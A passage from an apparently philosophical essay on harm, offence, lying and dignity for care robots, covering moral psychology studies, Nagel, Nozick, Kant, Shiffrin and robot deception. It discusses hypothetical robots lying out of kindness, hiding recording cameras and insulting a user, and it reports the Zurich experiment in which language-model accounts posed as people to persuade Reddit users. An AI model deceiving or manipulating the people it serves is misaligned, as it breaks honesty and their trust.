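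How often dumbfounding appears also depends on how researchers measure it. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) had earlier found rates of 16 and 20 per cent in two groups when they counted only people who admitted having no reason, and 24 and 32 per cent when they added those who wrote that the act was just wrong. The lecture page *Moral Dumbfounding* quotes a report by Haidt and Björklund that people given an extra mental task were dumbfounded more often, though their verdicts stayed the same. That suggests people can condemn an act without having a reason ready. They may still have seen a victim, because a quick impression that somebody will get hurt might also be hard to put into words.

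None of these studies shows whether the perception of harm comes before the verdict or after it. In Royzman and colleagues' third study, students who doubted that the siblings' relationship would survive were much more likely to condemn them, and disgust no longer predicted the verdict once the analysis accounted for these doubts. But the students had given their verdicts four weeks before anyone asked them about harm, and Royzman and colleagues concede that some may have inferred harm from their judgment that the siblings had done wrong. That possibility fits Schein and Gray's account, in which perceived harm and moral judgment influence each other, but it matters a great deal to a designer who wants to use perceived harm as evidence that an act is harmful.

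### Harm, injustice and impurity

People often see harm in an act without thinking it wrong. Piazza, Sousa and colleagues (2018), in *Which appraisals are foundational to moral judgment?*, give the examples of criminals suffering in prison and animals suffering in vaccine tests, which many people accept. They argue that injustice makes a harmful act seem wrong, meaning that the agent caused suffering without giving other people's interests their due, usually out of selfishness.

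In Piazza and colleagues' first study, 155 Americans described a wrong they had recently witnessed or heard about, then rated how wrong it was and how well ten descriptions fitted it. The researchers measured harm by asking whether the act caused pain or made someone's wellbeing worse, and injustice by asking whether it was unjust, unfair, selfish or dishonest. They then estimated how much each quality contributed to the wrongness ratings when the others were held constant. Injustice had a weight of 0.48 and harm 0.29, while impurity, disloyalty and disrespect for authority made no reliable contribution.

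This comparison favors injustice, because calling an act unjust comes close to calling it wrong. Piazza and colleagues repeated the analysis without that word at a reviewer's request, but "unfair" is almost as close to "wrong". They make the same complaint about Schein and Gray's earlier experiments, which used words such as "harmful" and "cruel". People may call adultery harmful because they condemn it, whether or not they have anyone's suffering in mind.

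Few people will recall a case of incest or flag burning when asked for a recent wrong. Piazza and colleagues therefore asked two more American samples, of 206 and 251 people, and a Greek sample to judge the same ten acts, including kicking a dog, mocking an overweight person's appearance, cursing one's parents and eating one's dead dog. Injustice again mattered a great deal, but this time impurity and disrespect for authority also contributed substantially. In an article for general readers, Piazza adds that people can see an act as harmful, unjust and disrespectful at once, and that each perception can make it seem more wrong. None of the ten acts was a lie or a trespass, but on these measures a lie would count towards injustice simply for being dishonest, even if the person deceived felt no pain.

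Defenders of the harm theory could reply that impurity and disrespect are kinds of perceived harm, to the soul or to the family. An essay published by SPSP, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, accuses Gray and his colleagues of a bait and switch on this point. It defends moral foundations theory, which holds that evolution has prepared people to moralise at least five kinds of concern, including harm, fairness, loyalty and purity. According to the essay, the harm theory is plausible only in a weak version that stretches "harm" to cover groups, institutions and spiritual matters. Duff made much the same complaint about the harm principle. The stretched version might still be true of how people think, but it would be of little use to a robot's designers, who would learn that people see harm in whatever they condemn and still not know what to forbid.

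### Concept creep

What people call harmful also changes over time. In *Concept Creep* (2016), the psychologist Nick Haslam described how his field had widened six of its terms: abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice. A term can spread to new kinds of conduct, as "abuse" did when psychologists extended it from beatings and sexual assault to emotional abuse and neglect. It can also spread to milder cases of the same kind. "Bullying" used to mean repeated and deliberate cruelty by a stronger child to a weaker one, but many writers have since dropped one or more of these conditions.

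Haslam's original evidence came mostly from definitions in research papers and diagnostic manuals. Vylomova, Murphy and Haslam (2019), in *Evaluation of Semantic Change of Harm-Related Concepts in Psychology*, looked for the same trend with two computer models that infer a word's meaning from the words around it. They trained the models on abstracts from psychology journals published between 1980 and 2019. "Trauma" and "harassment" had moved towards psychological meanings, and "addiction" had come to include gaming and the internet. This is good evidence that psychologists use the words more broadly, but weaker evidence that the public does. Some of the change may only reflect new subjects of research, such as internet addiction, which nobody could study in 1980.

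Haslam thinks that such changes are often well motivated, but he worries that they turn ordinary troubles into illnesses and encourage people to see themselves as victims. Widening the definition is easiest to justify for abuse. A man may never hit his wife but keep all the money, read her messages and stop her from seeing her friends. A definition that leaves this out because there are no bruises is too narrow. When someone calls a single rude email bullying, it is harder to see what earlier generations had overlooked.

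To tell these cases apart, we need to know what the conduct does to people. The controlled wife has lost much of her freedom and perhaps her health, while someone who receives one rude email has probably lost very little. But if harm is whatever people perceive as harm, these losses don't determine what counts as harm. The husband's conduct was harmless for as long as everyone saw it that way, and the wider use of "abuse" didn't correct a mistake.

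### A machine that learns from labels

Suppose the designers do train the robot on people's answers, and 60 of 100 labellers mark the undiscovered visit to the neighbour's flat as harmful. Perhaps 40 of them doubt that the visit will stay secret, just as students doubted that Julie and Mark's relationship would survive, while the other 20 think the entry itself harms the neighbour. The reasoning of the 40 would allow a robot to go in if it were certain to escape notice, but the 20 would still want it to stay out. Both groups give the same label, so the robot cannot learn the difference from it.

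Clearer instructions might not help. When students in a study by Royzman and colleagues were told that no harm had occurred, they gave fewer than one reason each on average, down from about two, but kept their beliefs and their verdicts. Labellers who are told to treat undetected visits as harmless may likewise stop marking them as harmful without changing their minds. The labels would then be cleaner but a poorer measure of what people think.

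The labels also depend on who gives them. In the early 1990s Haidt asked people in the United States and Brazil about acts such as cutting up an old flag to clean a bathroom. According to Royzman and colleagues, students and other well-off people in Philadelphia mostly saw nothing morally wrong as long as nobody was hurt, while poorer people, especially in Brazil, condemned the acts. When Royzman and colleagues put the flag case to 26 students at the University of Pennsylvania, 27 per cent called it morally wrong. If a company used the majority verdict of such a group, its robot would cut up the flag, but if it hired labellers from among the people who condemned the act, the robot would refuse.

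Such disagreements can affect people much more seriously. SPSP's *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, an essay from Gray's laboratory, mentions a Southern Baptist preacher who thanked the researchers for recognising that his congregation opposed gay marriage because they saw it as harmful. The essay presents this as support for the harm theory, and it may support it as a theory of psychology. But a robot trained on that congregation's labels might refuse to help the old woman write a card for her grandson's wedding to another man because it would class the wedding as harmful. Averaging the congregation's labels with other people's would reduce the supposed harm but not remove it.

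Leben warns about this kind of inheritance. He imagines training a machine on Aristotle, or on a respected citizen of Macedonia in his time, which would teach it to treat slavery as acceptable. He also compares moral learning with image recognition, where the best program's error rate in an annual competition fell from 28 per cent in 2010 to 3.5 per cent in 2015, below the 5 or 6 per cent typical of people. A program can recognise dogs better than people can because whether a picture shows a dog is a matter of fact. If harm is whatever the labellers perceive, there is no such fact apart from their labels, and a machine could never detect a harm that all of them had missed.

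### Projection

Leben's remark about imagined victims is also an objection to the perception view. People may perceive harm because they already disapprove of an act, and a machine that treats the perceived harm as a fact about the victim would then mistake a result of their disapproval for its cause. Experiments by Gray and his colleagues support Leben, finding that people quickly supply a victim when they hear of an act they condemn. Leben's remedy is his list of primary goods.

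A defender of the perception view can reply that somebody has to write the list, and that designers may add privacy to it only because trespass seems wrong to them. A list might therefore also be a projection, based on fewer people's views than a survey is.

Someone does have to choose what goes on any list, but the reply leaves out the reasons for the choice. Leben's test for including a good can lead him to set aside his own reactions, as it did with wealth beyond essential resources. Someone who disagrees with him about privacy can argue about what people need. On the perception view, if one person sees a victim in the empty flat and another does not, they have nothing to argue about, because neither can be wrong.

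Anyone who holds this view must also decide whose perceptions count. If only the victim's count, none of the acts in the undiscovered versions of the five cases is harmful, because the victim perceives nothing. If observers' perceptions count as well, whether combing the old woman's hair is harmful can depend on whether a stranger who has never met her disapproves. Neither answer takes into account that she told the robot not to do it.

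Designers can still use people's perceptions of harm as evidence. If a labeller says that the robot's visits will frighten the residents, designers can check that prediction by asking residents in buildings where people have found out about such visits. Another labeller may continue to see a victim after learning that nobody was frightened and nothing was lost. She may be projecting her disapproval, or she may have noticed that the robot had no right to be there, which is a reason to keep it out whether or not anyone calls the visit a harm.

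## Lies the victim never discovers and lies told out of kindness

Someone who thinks the robot wronged the neighbour by crossing his flat may still doubt that it made his life any worse. It is easier to believe that a lie can make someone's life worse even if they never discover it. If the old woman dies believing that her brother forgave her, she was mistaken about something she cared about deeply, and many people would feel sorry for her as well as angry with the robot.

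### The man betrayed behind his back

Nagel (1970), in *Death*, argues against the view that nothing can be bad for people unless they mind it, or that what you don't know can't hurt you. This view is one reason for denying that dying is bad for the person who dies. Nagel objects that it would also mean a man whose friends betray him, mock him behind his back and despise him while treating him politely suffers no misfortune as long as he never feels the effects.

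Nagel thinks the natural explanation is that discovering a betrayal makes people unhappy because it is bad to be betrayed. If betrayal were bad because it hurts to find out, it would be hard to see why finding out should hurt.

Gardner and Shute use nearly the same argument about rape and conclude that the undiscovered act is a wrong without being a harm, while Nagel concludes that the undiscovered betrayal is a misfortune for the man. The argument alone can't settle which conclusion is right, because it shows only that something bad happened before the discovery. If the man's friends owed him loyalty, their betrayal would make his distress reasonable even if his life had been going perfectly well.

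Another of Nagel's examples has no wrongdoer. A brain injury reduces an intelligent man to the mental condition of a contented infant, and a custodian satisfies all his remaining desires. He doesn't mind his condition, yet most people would call it a terrible misfortune for him. Nagel infers that a person's good or bad fortune depends on his history and what he could have been, as well as how he feels at the time. A hedonist can reply that the man has lost the pleasures of adult life, which is a loss of experience. The betrayed man may have lost no pleasure, so his case is harder for the hedonist to explain, but people might also be mistaking the wrong done to him for a misfortune.

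Nagel accepts that nobody can say when such misfortunes happen. He holds that some of them are relations between a person and facts outside his experience, or even outside his lifetime, so someone who makes a promise to a dying man and breaks it after his death still injures him. A machine that scored the woman's welfare hour by hour therefore could not assign the loss to any hour.

*Happiness and Ignorance* (2018), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, discusses the stock example of a happy wife who doesn't know that her husband is unfaithful. It calls the example stale and unconvincing, because happiness that someone sincerely feels is genuine. That seems right about happiness, but Nagel claims that a person's welfare may depend on more than happiness. In *Happiness and well-being*, Kneer and Haybron (2024) tested how ordinary people use a range of words for happiness and well-being,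 and found that the use of all of them depended far more on the state of mind of the person being described than on outside circumstances. So most people may agree with Nagel that deception matters and still think it matters much less than how the deceived person feels.

### The experience machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines a device that could give you any experience you wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, thinking you were writing a great novel or making a friend, and not knowing you were in the tank. Nozick expects most people to refuse to plug in for life. He suggests that they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it, and that they want contact with a reality that people did not make.

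Unlike Nagel's first case, the experience machine involves no betrayal, and you agree to the illusion before you forget about it. If plugging in would still make your life worse, the reason can't be that somebody wronged you.

In 1989 Nozick added an example closer to ordinary lying. He asks whether we would want our children to have a very satisfying life that depended on deceptions they would never detect. Critics only pretend to admire their work, a seemingly faithful partner has secret affairs, and their own children detest them. Such a person's enjoyment comes from believing he is loved, but he wants the love itself. Nozick also says that a connection with reality is valuable whether or not we desire it, which would put it on an objective list of what is good for people.

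Critics object that people may refuse Nozick's machine simply out of status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this objection by reversing the story. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man comes to your door, explains that your whole life has been a computer program because of a mix-up, and asks whether you would like him to unplug you. If people refuse Nozick's offer because they value reality, most of them should want to be unplugged.

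Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tested Nozick's original story on students and then tried to write a fairer one. In the new story, a stranger named Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine, where he had nearly all his best experiences. He must now choose permanently between life in the machine and life outside it, and he will not remember choosing. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, repeated the test but made Boris's two possible lives equally happy.

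| Experimenter and choice | Share choosing the machine |
|---|---|
| Weijers: you are in reality and may plug in | 16% |
| De Brigard: you are in the machine, and outside you are in a maximum security prison | 87% |
| De Brigard: you are in the machine, and outside you are a millionaire in Monaco | 50% |
| De Brigard: you are in the machine, and life outside is nothing like your life so far | 59% |
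| Weijers: Boris has lived half in each, and the machine is far more enjoyable | 55% |
| Rowland: Boris has lived half in each, and both lives would be equally happy | 10% |

The prison result proves little, since someone who values reality might still prefer a pleasant illusion to a cell, and only 24 people answered that version. The Monaco result is better evidence of an attachment to the status quo. But people who leave De Brigard's machine also leave everyone they know, so some may stay to keep their friends rather than out of inertia. Weijers reports experiments by Basil Smith suggesting that this may have considerably exaggerated the bias.

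Status quo bias also explains only part of the change in Weijers's results. In an earlier run, he compared a Boris who was offered a place in a machine with a Boris who had already spent half his life in one. The share who favoured the machine rose from 48 to 60 per cent, a difference of 12 points, but nearly 40 points separate Nozick's story from Weijers's final version. Choosing for a stranger and the wording probably also made a difference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* notes that a third of those who refused Nozick's original offer gave reasons that ignored the terms of the story, such as a fear that the machine would break down. De Brigard's *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) adds risk aversion as a possible influence.

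Rowland explains the 55 per cent by saying that people can value reality but value a large amount of pleasure more. When he removed the difference in pleasure, 73 of 81 people chose the real life for Boris. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises his study as badly flawed because he didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. The criticism is fair, but it is overstated because Rowland also asked people for their reasons, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference.

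There is a subtler problem with offering two equally happy lives. Geist (2024), in *Is The Experience Machine Fatal to a Utilitarian Conception of Justice?*, sets out Weijers's argument that reality is then a "freebie". Let x be the value of the experiences, which is the same in both lives, and y the value of contact with reality if it has any. Let p be your confidence that only experiences count. The expected values are

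real life = x + (1 − p)y

machine life = x

The real life is the better choice unless you are completely certain that only experiences count. Someone who is 99 per cent sure of hedonism should therefore still choose reality, just as they would take a free lottery ticket, so the choice reveals little about what they believe. This weakens Rowland's headline figure, but it does less to explain why most of his participants wrote that reality matters in itself.

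By the same reasoning, a robot should be honest whenever a lie would make the woman no happier than the truth. Kind lies are harder to judge because the truth would make her less happy. In the earlier numerical example, the truth about her brother lowers her happiness by 2 points. If honesty is worth either 5 points or nothing to her, telling the truth has the higher expected value only if the chance that honesty is worth 5 is above 40 per cent.

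Some philosophers suspect that moral judgments also distort these comparisons. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Shelly Kagan's example of a businessman who is happy because his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. A second man feels exactly the same, but his family and colleagues are all deceiving him for their own gain. Discussing similar pairs of lives, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggest that we prefer the real life because it does more good in the world, and mistakenly conclude that it is better for the person who lives it. That may be so if one man cures patients and the other only thinks he does, but it is less convincing if the only difference is whether a man's wife loves him.

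### Kant on lies that wrong nobody in particular

Immanuel Kant held that a lie can be wrong regardless of its effect on anyone's welfare. In *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797), he answers the French writer Benjamin Constant. Constant had objected to the claim that it would be a crime to lie to a murderer who asks whether our friend is hiding in our house. He held that we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that injures others.

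Kant grants that a false answer does no wrong to a murderer who unjustly forces us to say where his victim is. But he thinks it wrongs humanity in general. A liar does what he can to make people stop believing declarations, and without that belief, all rights based on contracts would lose their force. Lawyers of his time defined a lie as a false statement that injures another person. Kant says the definition doesn't need to mention injury, because a lie always injures somebody, "if not another individual, yet mankind generally".

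He also separates doing harm from doing wrong. In his view, if we truthfully tell the murderer that our friend is at home and the friend dies, our answer harmed the friend only by accident, and we did him no wrong. If we lie, we have done wrong even if nobody is harmed.

Kant's argument about consequences is weak. He imagines that we tell the murderer our friend is out, not knowing that the friend has slipped away, and that the murderer therefore meets him in the street. Kant holds us responsible for the death, but says an honest answer would have left us blameless whatever followed. But an honest answer can lead to a death just as easily, and more predictably. Kant can treat the two cases differently only if he has already shown that lying is forbidden.

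Elsewhere Kant is much more permissive. In *Kant on Lying as a Crime against Humanity*, Mahon (2012) says that Kant's *Doctrine of Right*, also from 1797, legally permits lies that do not deprive anyone of rights or property. Mahon sees no contradiction with the essay on the murderer, because a lie may violate no particular person's right and still wrong humanity. *Kant and the right to lie* (2011) narrows the ban in another way, explaining that Kant's legal sense of a lie covers only declarations, which are statements others may rely on. In *On Kant's Duty to Speak the Truth*, Mertens (2016) thinks the essay's position is beyond rescue, but that it makes sense as a claim about law, since Kant took truthfulness to be a condition of having a legal order.

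If the care robot tricked the woman into signing away her savings, it would violate her right to what is hers. The lie about her brother takes nothing that belongs to her, so on this account it might wrong humanity without wronging her in particular. That is hard to accept, because if she found out, she would think that she was the one who had been wronged.

The argument about credibility works better for machines than for the man at the door. A single lie that nobody discovers makes no one less trusting, but a company that lets its robots tell comforting lies sets a policy for every copy. Once customers know about that policy, a robot's reassurance will comfort them very little. Even if the brother really had forgiven the woman, she would have no reason to believe the robot when it told her so.

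### Shiffrin on the misuse of sincere speech

Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher and legal scholar, shares much of Kant's concern about lying but rejects his verdict that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer looking for his victim. In *Speech Matters* (2014), she argues that because people cannot see into one another's minds, they depend on sincere speech to learn what others think and need, to cooperate well, and to treat one another as they should. A liar presents as her own belief something she knows she does not believe, and so misuses the only reliable means people have of sharing their thoughts.

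On Shiffrin's definition, a person can lie without intending to deceive anyone. A witness who repeats a story that he knows nobody in court believes is still lying. Deception is a separate wrong, which often accompanies a lie but can occur without one, as when someone leaves a light on to make burglars think he is at home. On this view, the wrong of lying is in what the speaker does with her words, so a lie is no less wrong if the listener never discovers it.

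Shiffrin allows that in some settings people have good reason to suspend the expectation of truthfulness, so actors on a stage, for example, are not lying. Similarly, she thinks the murderer cannot expect a truthful answer about where his victim is, because he would use it to kill. He may still be entitled to sincerity about other things, such as the terms he is offered for giving himself up.

Shiffrin's account gives the old woman a more direct complaint than Kant's does, because the speaker presented as its belief something it did not believe. But her account assumes that the speaker has beliefs, and whether a care robot has any is disputed. If the robot has none, it cannot lie in Shiffrin's sense, though its words may still deceive. The company might then be the liar, if it designed the robot to present as true what the company knew to be false.

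### Kind lies and Asimov's "Liar!"

Herbie, the mind-reading robot in Asimov's "Liar!" (1941), lies because he counts hurt feelings as injuries. He tells the psychologist Susan Calvin that a colleague loves her, and she begins to wear make-up for the man. He also leads a mathematician to expect the director's job, and the mathematician openly defies the director. When Calvin learns that her colleague is engaged to someone else, Herbie tries to persuade her that she is dreaming.

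The director and the mathematician want Herbie to tell them what went wrong when he was built. Having a machine solve the problem would wound their pride, but not getting the answer would disappoint them. Calvin takes her revenge by repeating this dilemma to Herbie until he breaks down. A robot that must never hurt anyone's feelings has no permissible action when both answering and staying silent will hurt someone.

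Herbie's lies fail even by his own standard. He considers only the immediate pain an answer will cause, and Calvin ends up more humiliated than the truth would have left her. But a robot that was better at predicting pain would not necessarily be more honest. It would tell Calvin the truth, because she is bound to hear of the wedding, and lie to an old woman who will die before she can learn what her brother thinks. The story is a good argument against careless kindness, but it doesn't address kind lies that are never discovered.

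The hardest case for honesty is probably a person with advanced dementia who asks every morning where her husband is, though he died ten years ago. Each time she is told the truth, she grieves as if hearing it for the first time, and by lunch she has forgotten. A lie would not mislead her into a bad decision, because she no longer makes decisions that depend on the answer. If honesty is valuable only because it helps people run their lives, it seems to have little value here.

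Someone can accept a lie here without accepting Herbie's rule, which treats every hurt as a reason to lie to anybody. A robot often has a third choice, such as asking the woman to talk about her husband, which may comfort her without a false statement. That would satisfy a ban on lying, though a critic might still call it deceptive if the robot changed the subject to keep her thinking he was alive.

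### Whether robots should be able to deceive

Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell argue in *White Lies on Silver Tongues* (2017) that a robot that cannot recognise deceptive speech will be easy for malicious people to manipulate. They think a social robot must also be able to produce deceptive speech, because much of it helps people get along. To do either, a robot needs a model of what other people believe and want. It must also be able to recognise an ulterior motive, meaning a goal that takes priority over the norms of conversation, including truthfulness. Isaac and Bridewell would judge deceptive speech by its motive rather than its literal truth.

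This explains why a compliment on a bad haircut is better when it is meant kindly than when it comes from a robot trying to sell shampoo. But Herbie would pass this test, since his only aim was to spare people pain. Judging a lie by its motive also leaves out what the listener wanted. The woman may have told the robot that she would rather hear bad news than have her feelings managed.

John Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal* (2020), distinguishes three kinds of robot deception by what they are about. In external state deception, a robot misrepresents something outside itself, as when it lies about the brother. In superficial state deception, it appears to have a feeling or ability that it lacks, as when it says it missed her. In hidden state deception, it conceals an ability, as when it turns its head away while a camera in its back keeps recording her.

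Danaher regards a robot's concealed camera as the most serious kind of deception and compares it to betrayal. He is less troubled by a robot that tells someone it missed her. If the robot consistently behaves as a friend would, he doubts that its behaviour should count as deception.

In *We Need to Talk About Deception in Social Robotics!* (2021), Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey argue that a robot can deceive people even if nobody intended it to, because the false belief it creates is what matters. A lifelike face or a caring voice can lead people to overestimate what a robot can do, or to think that it is conscious. They may then trust it too much, or leave it to look after a child or an old person who needs human company.

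The Sharkeys hold that such deception is wrong when it harms individuals or society. Their objection would be much weaker if the woman's family visited as often as before and nobody relied on the robot for anything it did badly. Robert Sparrow had taken a stricter view in *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002), objecting to the comfort itself even if nothing else goes wrong. He argued that people who get much comfort from a robot pet must be deluding themselves about what it is, and that they have a duty, though perhaps a weak one, to see the world accurately.

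### The Zurich experiment

In April 2025 the moderators of the Reddit forum r/changemyview disclosed that researchers from the University of Zurich had been experimenting on its members. People go to the forum to state an opinion and invite others to change their minds. Over several months the researchers had used accounts run with language models to post more than 1,700 comments without telling anyone that a machine had written them, which the forum's rules forbade.

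Some of the accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a male rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, a second model first guessed the other person's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from past posts. The researchers falsely told this model that the users had given informed consent. In a draft paper that no journal has reviewed, they reported that the accounts' comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human comments.

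The researchers told the moderators about the study themselves, after collecting their data. They apologised for breaking the forum's rules but defended the experiment. They said that asking for consent would have spoiled it, and that a researcher had checked each comment for harm before it went up. They thought that learning how machines might manipulate opinion justified the risks. The university, replying to the moderators' complaint, said that the study had produced important insights and that risks such as trauma were minimal, so suppressing publication would be disproportionate. It had also formally warned the lead researcher.

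The moderators answered that people had come to the forum to talk to other people, and had not agreed to talk to machines or take part in an experiment. Members complained that the researchers had manipulated them and made it harder to trust anyone on the forum. Some were especially angry about the invented rape victim. The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without deceiving its members.

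Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment morally and legally wrong and said the company would make formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish. The university announced that its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

The two sides disagreed partly about the facts, since the moderators thought the experiment had damaged trust and might have distressed vulnerable people, while the university thought the risk was small. The university's ethics committee had also looked beyond risk, advising the researchers beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. But when the university considered publication, it asked what further harm the deception might have caused, whereas the moderators objected mainly to the deception itself and the missing consent. If the researchers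 had kept the study secret forever, members would have had no distress to report, nobody would have known to complain, and the university's estimate of the risk would have looked even better. But the moderators' objection would have been just as strong, because members would still have been deceived without their consent.

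## Insults, disrespect and dignity

If a home-care robot calls an old woman stupid when she isn't wearing her hearing aids and can't hear it, the insult doesn't change her beliefs, mood or prospects. A lie, by contrast, leaves someone with a false belief even if nobody discovers it. If the unheard insult is bad, the badness must be in the remark itself or in what it expresses.

An insult that people do hear can do four things. It may hurt the woman's feelings, so that she broods over it for an evening. It may offend a visitor who isn't hurt but is disgusted that anyone would speak to her like that. It may damage her reputation, if the pharmacist overhears it and starts discussing her tablets with her nephew instead of her. And it may express that she counts for less than other people, even if nobody believes it and nobody minds.

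Wright argues in *Harm and Offense Today* that insults only sometimes cause harm. Wright imagines someone insulting Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher, at the height of his moral powers. The emperor understands the insult, but it doesn't harm him, because he believes that wickedness harms only the wicked. Wright's conclusion seems right, but the Stoic is a poor model for the people a care robot looks after, and a consistent Stoic would also deny that theft or a broken leg had harmed him.

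The US Supreme Court took nearly the opposite view in *Chaplinsky v. New Hampshire* (1942), which denied constitutional protection to insulting words that "by their very utterance inflict injury". Wright points out that the court moved from offensive words to injurious ones without explaining the step.

### Offence as a lesser category

Feinberg's *Offense to Others* (1985) is the volume on offence in his series on the moral limits of the criminal law. He divides unpleasant experiences that need not be harmful into those that hurt and those that offend. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Questions on Feinberg, Offense to Others* (2023) quotes the definition, in which offended states include disgust, irritation, embarrassment, shame and boredom, which have little in common except that everyone dislikes them and they don't hurt.

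Feinberg ranks offence below harm because he thinks people have no interest, as such, in avoiding offence. Simpson, in *Regulating offense, nurturing offense*, finds this peculiar on its face and points to a simpler difference. Unlike harm, which people can suffer without knowing it, offence has to be felt. So the robot cannot have offended the woman who had taken out her hearing aids, though it may still have harmed her.

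Feinberg still thinks the law may sometimes forbid offensive conduct, for the same reason it forbids noise and stench. He asks readers to imagine riding a bus to an important appointment while other passengers eat vomit, have sex or mutilate a corpse. This conduct limits the rider's liberty by seizing her attention and keeping her from her own business, even though it doesn't set back her interests.

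Feinberg decides whether conduct is offensive enough to ban by weighing the seriousness of the offence against the reasonableness of the conduct. Brubaker's 1986 review of Feinberg's *Offense to Others* lists the considerations. An offence is more serious if it is intense, lasts long, is hard to avoid and reaches people who did not choose to expose themselves to it. The reasonableness of the conduct depends partly on where it takes place. Conduct is more reasonable if it is important to the person who engages in it or has social value, and less reasonable if it could be done elsewhere with less offence or is motivated by spite.

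Suppose the robot calls the woman stupid once a day. Each remark is brief and fairly mild, but she cannot easily avoid it, because the robot is in her home and she depends on it to remind her to take her tablets. Feinberg compares an unwanted obscenity on the radio to a mosquito bite, since the listener can switch the radio off, but the woman would lose her reminders if she switched off the robot. She agreed to have a robot, not to be insulted, unlike a man who asks a comedy program to make fun of him. Almost nothing counts in favor of the insults, because the robot has no way of life for them to serve, whereas a beggar needs the money and a satirist has something to say.

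Simester and von Hirsch (2002), in *Rethinking the Offense Principle*, object that Feinberg doesn't require people to have good reasons for taking offence. His test could therefore support a ban on begging if enough people found it sufficiently irritating, even though beggars have few other ways to live. They think conduct must be a wrong as well as offensive to justify a ban. A man who wears a garish orange tie may irritate a stranger, but he has no duty to avoid offending the stranger's taste. An insult is different, they argue, because people have a claim, grounded in human dignity, against intentionally demeaning treatment. The conduct must actually be insulting, for example because the speaker intends it as grossly derogatory and others understand it that way, and it isn't enough that somebody feels insulted.

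The difference would affect a robot that tried to avoid giving offence. A visitor who dislikes foreign languages may be irritated whenever the robot speaks Polish to the woman. His irritation counts under Feinberg's test, although her attachment to her own language would probably outweigh it. Simester and von Hirsch would not count it, because speaking Polish wrongs nobody. Their approach is better here, but it gives the designers more to do, because detecting irritation in the man's voice doesn't establish whether he has a legitimate complaint.

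Some writers make wrongdoing part of the definition of offensive conduct. *Offensive Conduct*, a 1990 dissertation, defines it as conduct that treats others without due consideration or respect, and holds that it is sometimes a harm and sometimes not. Because this definition doesn't require anyone to be offended, it could cover the unheard remark, which Feinberg's could not.

Taking too much notice of offence is also risky. Simpson suspects that laws against offensive conduct encourage people to take offence, and so increase the feelings they are supposed to prevent. He considers this effect probable but does not measure it. Sneddon, who describes offence as a bad feeling with a moral element, likewise thinks that people give claims of offence more credence than they deserve. If a robot dropped every subject at the first sign of displeasure, it would encourage people to show displeasure,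 and the most easily offended visitor would soon decide what it could say to the woman.

### Hate speech and standing

Some insults do most of their harm to people who don't see the speaker. Waldron (2009), in *Dignity and Defamation*, defends the hate speech laws of countries such as Denmark, Germany and Canada. He prefers the term "group libel" for what these laws target, because "hate" draws attention to the speaker's feelings and "speech" suggests words that don't last. He worries most about posters, leaflets and other lasting messages that present members of a group to every passer-by as unworthy of equal citizenship.

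In *The Harm in Hate Speech*, Waldron (2012) wants to protect people's dignity, not shield them from offence. He defines this dignity as a person's status as an ordinary member of society in good standing, with the same liberties, protections and powers as everyone else. He contrasts an attack on a group's dignity with a newspaper cartoon that shows a religious leader as a terrorist. The cartoon may offend believers deeply, but he thinks the law should leave it alone.

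People also need assurance that others will respect this status. A man who takes his children to school should not have to wonder whether the shopkeepers on the way will serve them. Waldron calls this assurance a public good because it comes from the whole visible environment and benefits everyone. Hate speech damages it by making some people unsure whether they are welcome.

If he is right, hate speech can be a harm on the interest view, since people have a stake in their standing whatever else they want. It can also damage that standing without their noticing. If leaflets against the man's group go up while he is abroad, his neighbours may treat him differently when he returns, and he may never learn why. The assurance is a little harder to classify, because he still feels assured until something goes wrong, even though he has already lost the grounds for his confidence.

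Simpson (2013), in *Dignity, Harm, and Hate Speech*, accepts much of Waldron's account of what it is like to live at the bottom of a social hierarchy, but denies that Waldron shows hate speech to be responsible for the hierarchy. Some hateful speech obviously harms a particular person, as when a man harasses a colleague with homophobic abuse for months, but not every hateful leaflet does. Simpson compares the general argument for restrictions to an argument about pollution, in which each act adds to damage that no single act causes. This argument works only if hate speech helps to create or sustain the hierarchy. If contempt for a group comes from elsewhere, and the leaflets are only a symptom of it, removing them will do little to improve the position of the group's members.

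Waldron has a partial answer. He says the immediate aim of hate speech laws is to reduce the visible presence of hatred, and he isn't trying to prove that they reduce discrimination or violence. A family that walks past a poster calling for its expulsion immediately loses some assurance, whatever the poster's long-term effects. This is convincing for a street covered with such posters, but less so for a single leaflet in a town where the courts, employers and schools treat the family well, because people also judge their standing by how these institutions treat them. Simpson's demand for evidence is therefore fair when someone proposes a general ban, and the answer may vary from place to place.

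The argument is also awkward to apply to machines. A robot's remark to one woman in her kitchen is neither public nor lasting. If 100,000 robots privately told the people in their care that the old are a burden, no passer-by would see a hateful message, so the visible environment would be unchanged. But the comparison with pollution would fit quite well, since together the remarks might lead many of those people to ask for less help.

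### Measured effects of harsh words

Aaron Roth and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested how a robot's remarks affect the people playing against it in *A Robot's Expressive Language Affects Human Strategy and Perceptions in a Competitive Game* (2019). Forty people each played 35 rounds against Pepper, a humanoid robot, in a game about guarding treasure. The game lets researchers compare a player's choices with the most rational ones. Pepper made encouraging comments to some players and discouraging ones to others, such as telling them they were terrible players. Everyone's play became more rational with practice, but the players Pepper criticised did worse than those it praised.

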